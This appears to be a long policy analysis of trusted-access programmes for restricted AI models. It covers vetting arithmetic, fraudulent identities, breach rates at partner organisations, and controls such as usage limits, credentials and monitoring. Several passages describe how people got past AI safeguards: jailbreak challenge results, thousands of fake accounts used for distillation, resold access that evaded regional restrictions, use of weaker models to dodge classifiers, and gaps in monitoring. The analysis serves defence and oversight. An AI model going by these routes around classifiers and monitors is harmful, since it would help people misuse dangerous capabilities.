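Anthropic made this process stricter in November 2025. It limited exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them, and began to assess whether an organisation's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. Even a legitimate and secure organisation can do work that a developer should not speed up.

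OpenAI's February 2026 pilot had two levels of access above ordinary use. The first, trusted access, was for potentially high-risk security work and was based on identity and other signs of trustworthiness. The second was an invitation-only programme that researchers and teams could ask to join if they wanted more capable or more permissive models. Trusted users still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid creating malware and testing other people's systems without authorisation. Tiers like these let a developer reserve its most expensive checks for the people who want the most dangerous tools.

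| Check | What a pass shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The documents belong to a real person | Whether the applicant is that person, and what they intend |
| Organisational legitimacy | The organisation exists and does real work | Who its employees are and whom the work serves |
| Need | The job calls for the access | Whether the employee will use it only for the job |
| Security practice | Outsiders would find a break-in harder | Whether insiders are honest |
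| Intended use | The stated purpose is acceptable | Whether the stated purpose is the real one |

In their published accounts, neither company says how many applicants it has refused, how many of those it suspected of bad intentions, or what background checks it runs on individual employees. Anthropic also redacted details of its manual process and its new harm criteria. Publishing the number of refusals would help an infiltrator very little, and the US programme for dangerous pathogens already publishes its own.

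### Vetting as a test

Let π be the share of applicants who are malicious, s the share of those that the check catches, and r the share of honest applicants that it wrongly rejects. The malicious share of the people admitted is then

π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − r)]

The share of admitted users who are malicious is the number of malicious applicants who pass the check divided by the total number who pass. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 applicants is malicious, and that the check catches 90% of them and rejects 10% of honest applicants. Of 10,000 applicants, 10 are malicious and one gets in, alongside 8,991 honest users. The malicious share falls from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 9,000 admitted users.

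Growth in user numbers can cancel that improvement. A programme with 1,000 unchecked users and one with 9,000 checked users would each have one expected threat actor. A programme that kept growing as fast as Project Glasswing's partner count did between April and June 2026 would cancel a ninefold improvement in just over three months.

When π is small, the gain is very nearly (1 − r)/(1 − s). The rates below all assume that 1 in 1,000 applicants is malicious.

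| Malicious applicants caught (s) | Honest applicants rejected (r) | Rate among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 90% | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 99% | 10% | 1 in 90,000 |

A check that rejects honest and malicious applicants at the same rate doesn't change the share of malicious people among approved users, however many it turns away. A job interview that tests only skill may have this flaw. Rejecting more honest applicants without catching more malicious ones raises that share. A developer with a fixed number of places would need more applicants to fill them, and the extra applicants would include more threat actors.

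The table also shows a tenfold difference between catching 90% and catching 99%. Few developers could tell which they achieve, because known threat actors are so rare. They could test this by having testers submit false but plausible applications. If reviewers caught all of 30 such applications, the developer could be fairly confident that reviewers miss no more than about one in ten applicants of that kind. Showing that they miss no more than one in a hundred would take about 300 applications, all of them caught.

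Vetting also excludes honest applicants. In the example with 10,000 applicants, the developer rejects 1,008 people, of whom only nine are malicious. The other 999 are legitimate scientists or defenders, so a refusal is very weak evidence against the person refused.

The US National Research Council did a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) for a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 honest employees. A more lenient test that flagged only about 40 people would miss eight of the spies. Among employees who pass, the sensitive test lowers the rate of spies about fourfold, and the lenient one lowers it by only about a fifth. AI developers have not disclosed using polygraphs for this purpose, but the example suggests that even a ninefold gain is ambitious.

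Vetting may also reduce the number of threat actors by more than it reduces the danger. Suppose the ten malicious applicants are eight amateurs and two professionals with excellent false papers. A check that catches all the amateurs and neither professional has an s of 80%. If only the professionals could have caused a disaster, the check has not lowered the risk of disaster.

### False identities

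The formula assumes that each person applies once, but threat actors can prepare for a check and try again after a refusal. The best-known evidence of how well they do comes from hiring. North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs abroad under stolen or invented identities, mainly to earn money for the state. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who hosted laptops for such workers in her Arizona home, to eight and a half years in prison. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities and got workers into 309 American businesses.

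KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff to recognise deception, hired a North Korean worker in 2024. The applicant used a stolen American identity and an altered photograph, and passed four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because the person whose identity was stolen had a clean record. KnowBe4 discovered the problem only when the new employee's laptop began loading malware.

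These cases show that ordinary checks can fail, but we cannot calculate s from them without knowing how many applicants failed to get in. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, gave such a number for his own company in December 2025, when he said it had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. Amazon cannot count any it may have hired without noticing.

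Most of these workers wanted salaries rather than weapons, but a partner that hired one onto its security team could still give a hostile state access to a restricted model, even if the developer had vetted the partner perfectly.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, shows how easily people can use ordinary accounts under false identities. The Chinese AI company Moonshot relayed its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A China-based user developing an anti-torpedo weapon posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector. One extortionist claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) from two of the companies they had attacked, a record that a reviewer could easily take as proof of good character.

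The same report contains some of the best evidence for restricted access. Since February, Anthropic had disrupted attempts by seven Chinese laboratories to copy its generally available models through distillation, but it had observed no such attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Alibaba's campaign alone used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak, and getting that many through a manual review would be very hard.

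Someone who wants help with a single attack may need only one account. If a check catches 90% of false applications and a refused applicant can return under a new name, seven attempts give a slightly better than even chance of getting an account. This assumes the attempts are independent. The odds fall if a reviewer recognises a repeated story and rise if the applicant learns from each refusal.

Bans have a similar weakness. In May 2026, Anthropic banned an operator who was reselling covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

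### Scientists with real affiliations

That operator's customers were a harder problem for vetting, because many of them were real scientists. They appear in the first of five cases where Anthropic found biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have looked for changes that make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Knowledge of such changes can help both vaccine developers and weapon makers. Based on the application, the researchers appeared to be civilians, but a military research institute was to host the work.

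In the second case, a researcher with a credible institutional background planned work on bird flu in mammals over several weeks and thousands of messages. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help.

In the third case, a customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the research focused on weakening a virus. The last two cases involved toxins and state-supported research with largely medical aims. A researcher in one of them told Claude to keep the proteins' identity vague in official progress reports.

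These cases show what some applicants to a biology programme might look like. They do not show that Anthropic's vetting failed, because none of these people had passed it. Anthropic could refuse these scientists because they had evaded its regional restrictions. A similar scientist in a permitted country could have a real identity, employer and need for the model. A reviewer might worry only about the intended use, and the applicant would have a plausible medical explanation for it.

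The applicant might even believe the explanation. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Checking such a person's honesty would not reveal the problem, because the person is honest. The harm criteria that Anthropic added in November 2025 are more useful here because they cover what the organisation does as well as what the applicant says.

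Refusing everyone from suspicious institutions would be crude, because it would stop the few worrying projects but also reject every honest scientist there. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic concludes from the five cases that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The cases support its argument that classifiers alone are not enough, because the same technical question can have a medical or a military purpose. The argument that vetting solves the problem is weaker. A reviewer can consider an applicant's employer, funding and country, which a classifier reading one conversation usually cannot, but will often still be unsure of the applicant's purpose.

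### Employees, and changes after admission

A developer that approves an organisation learns little about each of its employees. Anthropic can review a large life sciences company's security, but the company decides whom to hire. Exempting only employees who need the access may still reduce the risk substantially because fewer people have it, even though this does not test anyone's character. If only 500 of 10,000 employees qualify, the expected number of malicious insiders with access falls twentyfold, provided those 500 are no more likely than their colleagues to be malicious. Checking all 10,000 with a method that catches 90% of threat actors would reduce it tenfold.

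It is unknown whether the rule has had this effect. In February 2026, three months after Anthropic introduced it, one company could still use up to 10,000 exemptions. Needing the model is also not evidence that a user is harmless, because the biologists with the best reasons to use it are often those most able to act on a dangerous answer.

Vetting at admission can detect only hostile intentions that already exist, and most known insiders turned hostile after they joined. If three in four insiders turn hostile after joining (a share invented for illustration), a check that catches 90% of those who arrive hostile prevents only about 23% of all insider cases.

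Repeating the checks can lower the risk. Claude Gov's users, for example, hold government clearances that require continuing vetting. But Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began spying for the Soviet Union in 1985, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991.

### The developers' case that misuse is unlikely

Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to give trusted users a model version with reduced safeguards only if other controls provided "equivalent levels of assurance". Anthropic argued that a threat actor could exploit such an exemption mainly by winning approval or by taking over an approved customer's access. Vetting makes it harder to win approval, security requirements and searches for leaked keys make it harder to take over access, and monitoring trusted customers could expose either. Anthropic concluded that this kind of misuse was unlikely.

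The argument that vetting lowers risk is strongest for attackers who need a lot of help, because an impostor would have to deceive the reviewers and then avoid suspicion for weeks or months. Exemptions may even make the classifiers safer, because a biologist who can apply for an exemption has less reason to look for a jailbreak that others could copy.

The difficulty of jailbreaks makes exemptions more valuable to an attacker. In a public challenge against an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, and successful jailbreaks usually produced less detailed answers than an unguarded model gives. An attacker with an exempt account would get full answers without that work. Someone prepared to spend 50 hours on a jailbreak might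 spend as long on a false application, or apply for a job at an exempt company.

The published evidence for equivalent assurance is also thin. For this requirement, the May 2025 report refers readers to a section on access controls. The public version of that section has two sentences, in which Anthropic states that some users with legitimate business needs get exemptions and that it vets them manually. Anthropic wrote that it could not base a numerical estimate of the overall risk on solid real-world statistics, so "unlikely" could mean a 1% chance or a 20% chance.

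In February 2026, Anthropic repeated the argument with a slightly weaker conclusion, calling this kind of misuse "unlikely, though not implausible".

The classifier gap at Anthropic's vendors was a severe test of the argument. The Next Web reported that many of those vendors could not have stopped even a "CB-1" threat actor. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's models, describes CB-1 as covering help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. At those vendors, s may therefore have been close to zero even for relatively unskilled threat actors.

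In February, Anthropic knew of at most about 10,300 exempt users outside government. If we add the vendors' 50,000 workers, roughly five in six people with unguarded access had never gone through Anthropic's own vetting. Suppose the same share of each group was malicious to begin with, and Anthropic's vetting cut that share to a ninth among the customers it knew about. The expected number of threat actors across both groups would fall by only about 15%.

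Anthropic's other controls did not make up for the missing vetting. Anthropic was already regularly sending identical prompts through its own service and those of Amazon and Google to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each, but these tests did not reveal the gap on the vendors' platforms.

thezvi makes a criticism of Anthropic's misalignment analysis that applies here as well. A developer that lists eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with each has shown little about a danger missing from the list. Anthropic's February list of ways to get sustained help with a weapon also had eight entries, one of them redacted, but the report overlooked the vendors' platforms.

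Anthropic may still be right that a customer it has vetted and exempted is unlikely to misuse the exemption. It has published no case of such misuse. But it wrongly treated those customers as nearly everyone with unguarded access, so its confidence in them did not justify its confidence about the overall risk.

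## How likely is it that a partner organisation is compromised?

An outsider can take over an honest user's account. The earlier calculations used an invented figure of 1% for q, the yearly chance that an outsider compromises a partner organisation and reaches the restricted AI system. No developer has published a measured rate, so any estimate has to start from evidence about breaches in general.

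For a breach at a partner to cause serious harm through the AI system, an outsider must first get into the organisation's network or accounts, which has a yearly chance of b. The intruder must then reach a login or key for the restricted model, with chance c, and use it to do serious harm, with chance h. The yearly chance that an intruder reaches a login or key is q = b × c, and the yearly chance of serious harm is b × c × h.

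Published breach rates measure only b. Researchers usually count an incident when a company loses data or service, and they do not record whether the intruder could have reached an AI account. Most intruders are not looking for one. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found ransomware in 48% of breaches, and a gang that locks a hospital's files can collect a ransom without opening the hospital's AI account. Using a breach rate as q would therefore greatly overstate the risk.

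There is even less evidence on h. The full version of the study, Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), includes data from Anthropic on 793 threat actors it had acted against for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of them as high or critical risk, so most people who misuse a model may do limited damage. But someone who can break into a well-defended company to reach a restricted model is probably far more capable than the average actor in that group.

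### How often outsiders break in

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) has the most carefully drawn sample, a random selection of 2,112 UK businesses surveyed in late 2025 for the country's science and technology ministry (DSIT). Of businesses with at least 250 employees, 69% had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten. By sector, the share ranged from 31% in retail and wholesale to 63% in information and communication, with finance at 44%.

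These headline figures are a poor guide to b because they include fraudulent emails that fooled nobody. Only 3% of large businesses reported that outsiders had got into their files or networks, and 6% had suffered a cyber crime other than phishing. The survey reached 155 large businesses, so 3% is about five companies, and sampling error alone could put the true share between 1% and 7%. Some other businesses may have had intruders without knowing it.

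A Statistics Canada survey found that cyber security incidents affected 16% of Canadian businesses in 2023, down from 21% in 2019.

The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), from the research firm Cyentia Institute, estimated that a typical firm had a 9.3% chance of a significant incident in a year, up from 2.5% in 2008. It used a database of more than 150,000 incidents, compiled from company filings, breach notices, lawsuits and other public records. As an estimate of b, the 9.3% figure is inflated by accidents and attacks that only knock a service offline, but lowered by the many break-ins that never become public.

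Cyentia had earlier estimated a much higher risk for the biggest companies. It put the yearly chance of a data breach at about one half for the 250 American firms with the highest revenue, and at 2% for small and mid-sized firms (reported in Claims Journal, 2020).

| Source | Organisations | What it counts | Share or chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Large British businesses | Any breach or attack, including phishing emails | 69% |
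| DSIT | Large British businesses | Cyber crime other than phishing | 6% |
| DSIT | Large British businesses | Outsiders in files or networks | 3% |
| Statistics Canada | Canadian businesses, 2023 | Being affected by an incident | 16% |
| Cyentia Institute | A typical firm, 2024 | A significant incident, from a model | 9.3% |
| Claims Journal | The 250 largest US firms, 2020 | A data breach, from a model | about 50% |

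The table omits Verizon's collection of breaches, the best known, because it covers only organisations that were breached and so cannot show what share of all organisations are. Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers, supplied records of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Verizon calls the data a "sample of convenience" and warns readers in an appendix not to treat its percentages as their own chance of an attack.

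The records are more useful for showing how intruders work. When errors and misuse by insiders are excluded, attackers first got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches and through stolen credentials, such as passwords, in 13%. But they used stolen credentials at some stage in 39%. An intruder who gets in through a software flaw and then collects passwords may well obtain the one for the AI system.

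### Are strong companies safe partners?

Even a leading technology company can be compromised. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) names Microsoft, Apple and Google among the companies with access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. State-backed hackers have broken into Microsoft at least twice since 2023.

In the summer of 2023, a Chinese group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations that used Microsoft's email service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*. CIO Dive reports that the group stole about 60,000 emails from the US State Department. The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to recognise genuine logins. TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack* reports that the key dated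 from 2016 and should have been retired long before. Combined with another flaw, the key could have opened any account on the service.

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, which studied major incidents, investigated the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The Board blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, especially for a company on which so many others depend.

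Microsoft disclosed the other intrusion in January 2024. A Russian state group had guessed the password of an old test account that didn't require a second proof of identity (multifactor authentication). The group then got into the email of senior leaders and security staff. Microsoft noticed the intrusion about seven weeks after it began. In March, Microsoft added that the group had used information from the emails to access some of the company's source code.

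Microsoft employs some of the world's best security specialists, but the attackers needed only one neglected key or one forgotten account, and a company of that size has many of both. The Russian case is also a warning about accounts with no obvious value, because a patient intruder got from one such test account to some of the company's most sensitive material.

In a more limited breach in 2025, intruders copied business contact details from a customer database that Google kept with the software company Salesforce. The incident would count towards b in most breach statistics, but nothing Google disclosed suggests that it brought the intruders closer to an AI system.

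These cases show that a strong reputation is not enough to justify setting b near zero. They do not show that Microsoft is a worse partner than companies with cleaner public records, since it is among the most attacked companies in the world and few others have had an official board examine their failures.

Statistics on company size support the same conclusion. Relative to their number, companies with revenue above $100 billion appear in Cyentia Institute's incident records hundreds of times as often as the smallest firms. They have more accounts, subsidiaries and enemies, and find it harder to keep an incident quiet. Their yearly risk has fallen since 2008, though the study gives the drop as 50% in one place and a third in another. Over the same period, the risk for firms with revenue below $100 million more than doubled.

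### Suppliers that many partners share

A partner also depends on the security of companies that supply its software and services. Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's latest data, up from 30% a year earlier. The share was 61% in manufacturing, 34% in finance and 32% in healthcare.

Verizon's figure of nearly half of all breaches covers cases where attackers exploited a flaw in a supplier's product, where a supplier was hosting the stolen data, or where a supplier's connection to the customer gave the attackers a way in. Cases of the first kind count even if nobody broke into the supplier, so the figure is not the share of breaches that began with a break-in at a supplier.

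One recent campaign combined the last two. Attackers stole access tokens, which work much like passwords, from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for Salesforce. They used the tokens to take data that the add-on's customers kept with Salesforce. A partner that pastes its key for a restricted model into an outside security tool takes a similar risk, because anyone who breaches the tool's maker may be able to use the key.

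SolarWinds is the best-known example of one supplier exposing many customers. In 2020, investigators found that Russian state hackers had hidden a back door in an update to the company's network management software. As many as 18,000 customers installed the update. The White House later said the hackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

The hackers therefore followed up on fewer than 1 in 100 of the customers whose networks they could have entered. Because they chose whom to pursue, this low rate is reassuring for an average customer but not for an organisation with something they wanted. A partner in a restricted AI programme should assume that similar hackers would make it a priority.

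The 2026 breach at Mercor, the AI training startup, indirectly helped the forum members who gained access to Mythos Preview. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the breach exposed information about Anthropic's past practices, which the members used to guess where the model was. A supplier with no access to a restricted model can therefore still weaken the restriction if its files help someone else gain access.

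The compromise of one Project Glasswing partner may lead to the compromise of others. Anthropic said in June that many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations around the world rely on. An intruder who corrupted one partner's software could reach other partners that had installed it. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition*, which examines incidents that spread beyond one victim, found that supply chain compromises harmed the largest number of other firms.

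Few organisations check this risk carefully. In the DSIT survey, only 48% of large businesses and 15% of all businesses reviewed the security of their immediate suppliers. Verizon found that only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts. Resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months.

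### Why access attracts intruders

All these rates come from before most organisations had access to a restricted AI model. Cyentia's data end in 2024 and Verizon's in October 2025, six months before Project Glasswing began. An organisation that joins a programme gives attackers a new reason to target it, so its past record may understate its future risk.

Besides the model, an intruder could steal a partner's records of software flaws. By June, Glasswing's initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic described checking, disclosing and fixing them as the new bottleneck. Some partners presumably hold long lists of flaws that nobody has yet fixed. An intruder who copied such a list would have targets without sending the model any requests, a harm that q does not include.

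David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could reach Mythos Preview, China must already have done so. Lindner offered no direct evidence, and a foreign intelligence service might not have been able to use the forum's route through a contractor. But his point about motive is reasonable, because governments that spend years trying to read diplomats' email would probably put some effort into reaching a model that finds unknown flaws in major operating systems.

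The extra attention should matter least for the most famous partners. Chinese and Russian hackers were already trying to break into Microsoft, so giving them another reason may change little. A water company or a small nonprofit that maintains widely used software may never have faced such attackers. Admission to a programme could raise both b and c for these partners.

### The case for large partners

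DSIT suggests that small businesses may report fewer incidents partly because they monitor their systems less well, so large organisations may seem more at risk than they are. Large businesses are also better prepared to respond: 76% have a formal plan for incidents, compared with 21% of the smallest. The share of large businesses that suffered a cyber crime other than phishing fell from 15% to 6% in a year, but some of that drop may be chance because the sample included so few of them.

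Within finance, the weakest partners may be mid-size firms. The US Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025) compared preparedness scores with revenue and found a U-shaped pattern. Large financial firms were investing heavily in security, while mid-size firms' security might not have been keeping up with the risks they faced. A developer that expands from global banks to regional ones should not assume that the smaller banks are more secure.

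Detection is especially valuable here because the developer can cut off access as soon as somebody notices an intruder. A breach that would permanently expose a company's customer records may give an attacker only a few days of access to the AI system.

This advantage depends on somebody noticing the intrusion. In 2023, the State Department detected the Chinese intruders before Microsoft did, even though Microsoft was better equipped. Intrusions are probably shorter on average at large partners, but Russian hackers spent seven weeks inside Microsoft, which would be ample time to misuse a restricted model.

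### Estimating q

There are no published data on c, the chance that an intruder reaches the AI system. One way to estimate it is to separate spies, who may look for a restricted model, from criminals who want money. As a guess, suppose spies reach the AI system in 30% of their break-ins and all other intruders in 2%. Verizon's figures for the share of breaches motivated by espionage then give a value of c for each sector, and Cyentia Institute's incident rates can serve as b.

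| Sector | Incident in a year (b) | Breaches with an espionage motive | Chance of reaching the AI system (c) | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 6.8% | 3% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Healthcare | 9.1% | 2% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Information | 8.4% | 16% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Utilities | 4.5% | 71% | 21.9% | 1.0% |
| Public sector | 10.9% | 33% | 11.2% | 1.2% |

Utilities have the fewest incidents in the table, but their q is about five times that of banks because spies cause a much larger share of their breaches. A developer that ranked applicants by breach rate alone would wrongly rank banks as riskier than utilities. If access to a restricted model attracted enough spies to raise the espionage share of breaches at banks from 3% to 15%, their q would double to about 0.4%, even if the total number of breaches stayed the same.

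The calculation treats every incident as a break-in and combines two datasets that count different things. The 71% for utilities may also reflect a few large campaigns, because Verizon collected records of some espionage campaigns in bulk. The ranking of sectors is therefore more useful than the exact percentages.

Both b and c are uncertain, so the three cases below give a wider range. The low case takes b from the share of British businesses that found outsiders in their files or networks, and assumes that few employees have access and that their logins are hard to steal. The middle case rounds Cyentia's rate for a typical firm up to 10% and assumes that 15% of intruders are spies, close to the share of outsider breaches that Verizon attributes to state-affiliated groups. The high case uses the 2020 estimate for the largest US companies and assumes that one intruder in five reaches the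 AI system.

| Case | b | c | q | Chance of at least one compromise among 200 partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 1% | 0.03% | 6% |
| Middle | 10% | 6% | 0.6% | 70% |
| High | 50% | 20% | 10% | almost 100% |

The last column assumes that partners are compromised independently, which is untrue because they share suppliers. The high case is probably too pessimistic, because a high b tends to go with a low c. A very large company may have a breach somewhere every other year, but most of those breaches will be in a shop, a subsidiary or a customer database, far from the few people who use the restricted model. The low case is probably too optimistic for partners that state-backed hackers are targeting.

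For most partners, a yearly chance of compromise between 0.1% and 3% seems defensible. The low end is roughly a 3% chance of a breach multiplied by a 3% chance that the intruder then reaches the AI system, and the high end is 15% multiplied by 20%. The invented 1% used earlier falls within this range. With 50 partners, the yearly chance of at least one compromise would be between 5% and 78%.

Serious harm should be much rarer than compromise. At the middle value of q, a programme with 200 partners would have an average of 1.2 compromises a year. If one intruder in ten used the model to do serious harm, which is another guess, such harm would occur about once every eight years.

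## What limits the harm once a trusted user or partner is compromised?

With the middle estimate of q, a programme with 200 partners would have about 1.2 compromises a year. The damage from each one depends on what the account lets an attacker do, how fast they can work and how long they have before somebody stops them. As a rough approximation,

harm = harm per answer × answers per day × days of exposure

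The last factor is the exposure window, which runs from the start of the harmful use until somebody stops it. It is the time to discovery plus the time to containment. A thief who used a stolen account to get two useful answers an hour, day and night, would get 48 for each day of the window.

| Time to discovery | Time from discovery to containment | Answers the thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 90 minutes | 1,347 |
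| 28 days | none | 1,344 |
| 1 day | 90 minutes | 51 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 96 |

If a theft takes four weeks to discover, containing it instantly would deny the thief only three more answers, whereas discovering it within a day would deny about 1,300. Even with a slow response, discovery within a day would leave the thief with a fourteenth of the original total. Anthropic's 90-minute response to the contractors' stolen key could not undo the weeks of access before the tip arrived. Across the whole programme, 1.2 compromises a year would mean about 34 days of hostile access if each lasted four weeks, and just over one day if each lasted a day.

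Harm depends on what the attacker is trying to do, not just on how many answers they get. Anthropic assumes that a novice building a biological weapon needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, cutting off the compromised account within a day would prevent nearly all of the harm. An attacker who needs one working exploit might have it within an hour. Early discovery therefore protects better against slow biological projects than against cyberattacks, where limits on what the account can do matter more.

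### What each measure covers

| Measure | Routes it limits | Routes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access limited to a task or domain | Insiders, thieves and intruders with aims outside that domain | Anyone with harmful aims inside it |
| Exemption from only some classifiers | Use of an exemption for a different kind of harm | Harm in the exempt field; a developer's error that turns off the other classifiers |
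| Usage limits | Resale of access; copying a model through its answers | Attackers who need only a few answers |
| Logging and review | Every route that passes through the logged system | Unlogged platforms; misuse that looks like ordinary work |
| Short-lived credentials tied to devices | Stolen keys, shared logins and former employees | Current insiders; intruders who control an approved device |
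| Isolated networks | Remote thieves and most network intruders | Insiders on the network |
| Approval by two people | A lone insider or a single stolen account | Collusion; approvers who don't look |
| Watching for leaked keys | Keys that thieves sell or post | Keys that thieves keep to themselves; insiders |
| Revocation | Every route except stolen weights, once somebody notices | Answers already saved; a return under a new name |

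Malicious insiders appear most often in the last column because most of these measures check whether the right person is using the account, and a malicious insider passes that check.

### Limiting what an account can do

OpenAI's trusted access programme for security work, now called Daybreak, approves a named organisation, workspace and software project, and requires customers to use the access only for internal security work. They may not resell it or build it into products for others. OpenAI says users of the GPT-6.2 models get fewer refusals only if they have the programme's "Red" approval and Daybreak is switched on for the request. A key stolen from an approved company's customer service chatbot would therefore give a thief only the ordinary model. But someone who takes over an approved security engineer's account can probably switch Daybreak on as easily as the engineer can.

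Some safeguards still apply to approved users. In the version of the programme built on GPT-5.5, OpenAI continued to block help with stealing passwords, evading detection, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. The block on exploiting other people's systems is hard to enforce, because the model often has only the user's word about who owns a system. A developer could ask each partner to register its own systems and software in advance, then block or review requests that concern anything else. That would work well for a bank testing its own network but badly for a researcher who looks for flaws in widely used software.

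Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which Anthropic exempts users from certain classifiers only and reserves the right to turn them back on if it suspects misuse. A vaccine company that needs to ask about viruses doesn't need help breaking into computers, so a narrow exemption makes its accounts less useful to most thieves. However, it doesn't stop the company's own virologists from misusing the access they need for their work.

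Usage limits work best against misuse that takes many requests. If a developer allowed each account 200 requests a day, someone collecting 10,000 transcripts to train an imitation model would need 50 days. But an intruder who controlled 50 accounts at one partner could finish in a day, so limits need to apply to each organisation as well as each account. The number of requests is also becoming a poor measure of use, because one request can set an AI agent working for hours. A limit on total computing would reflect that better.

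Usage limits also restrict honest users, who often need the most usage in an emergency. A hospital's security team may want to check thousands of files on the day it discovers an intruder. A sensible policy would let the partner raise its limit quickly, after a call to a person the developer already knows.

### Securing the account

Since 1 June 2026, individuals who use OpenAI's most permissive cyber models have had to turn on its Advanced Account Security. OpenAI says organisations can instead attest that their staff use a phishing-resistant login method. An attestation is weaker than a technical requirement because the developer relies on the partner's own description of its security.

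Anthropic protects its model weights more strictly than this. ai.rud.is lists ten controls, including hardware security keys, authorised devices, approval by two people and a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts. If partners also had to log in every hour, with each login tied to a device, a copied credential would be nearly useless. This would not stop an intruder who controls the employee's laptop, because the laptop would keep renewing the login. Hourly logins are also awkward for automated security tools, which run overnight with nobody present to log in and often use long-lived keys.

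An isolated network goes further by making the model unreachable from the internet. Claude Gov runs on such networks, which the US government accredits and staff use from approved locations. A foreign hacker would need access to the network as well as a password. But the developer may also be unable to see any activity on the network, so the exposure window for a malicious insider depends on the government's own monitoring.

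Requiring a second person's approval can stop a lone insider if the approver pays attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of the permission requests they received from its AI agents, and that they looked less carefully as the requests multiplied. These users were supervising software rather than colleagues, and many of the requests were presumably harmless. Still, the result suggests reserving approval for rare and serious steps, such as adding a user, removing a classifier or running an attack tool against a live system. Someone who had to approve a colleague's every question to the model would soon approve them all without checking.

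Anthropic also pays outside firms to search criminal markets for leaked keys, especially those of organisations with exemptions. The searches are cheap and produce few false alarms, because a customer's key in a public listing is clearly a problem. But they find only keys that are advertised for sale. An intelligence service would have no reason to sell a key it wanted to use, and an employee who lends a login to a friend leaves no trace on criminal markets.

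When a developer finds a problem, it can close the account, cancel the key or restore the classifiers. Restoring the classifiers is the mildest of these and should be used more, because a developer can justify it on much weaker suspicion. An honest scientist who loses an exemption for two days while somebody checks a suspicious request loses only some time, but closing the account might end the project.

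### From discarding data to keeping it

The measures above shorten the exposure window only if somebody notices the misuse, and developers have changed their minds about how to detect it. In May 2025, Anthropic described offline monitoring, which analyses conversations after the model has answered, as an important backstop to its classifiers. Offline monitoring can be more accurate because it can use more time and computing power, but it can't block an answer the user has already received.

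By February 2026, Anthropic had de-emphasised offline monitoring because, as its risk report put it, "we haven't found it to be actionable enough to prioritize". Yet the same report cited continuing monitoring of trusted customers as one reason to think that misuse of an exemption was unlikely. The two statements may be compatible, because Anthropic had used offline monitoring mainly to find jailbreaks, which exempt users do not need, and may have monitored trusted customers through a separate system. Even so, a developer that finds monitoring of its general traffic hard to act on should explain why it relies on monitoring of customers whose dangerous questions are often legitimate.

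Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required all requests and answers on Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days, including for business customers whose contracts had previously exempted them from storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. An attacker may, for example, send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something. Each viewing is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

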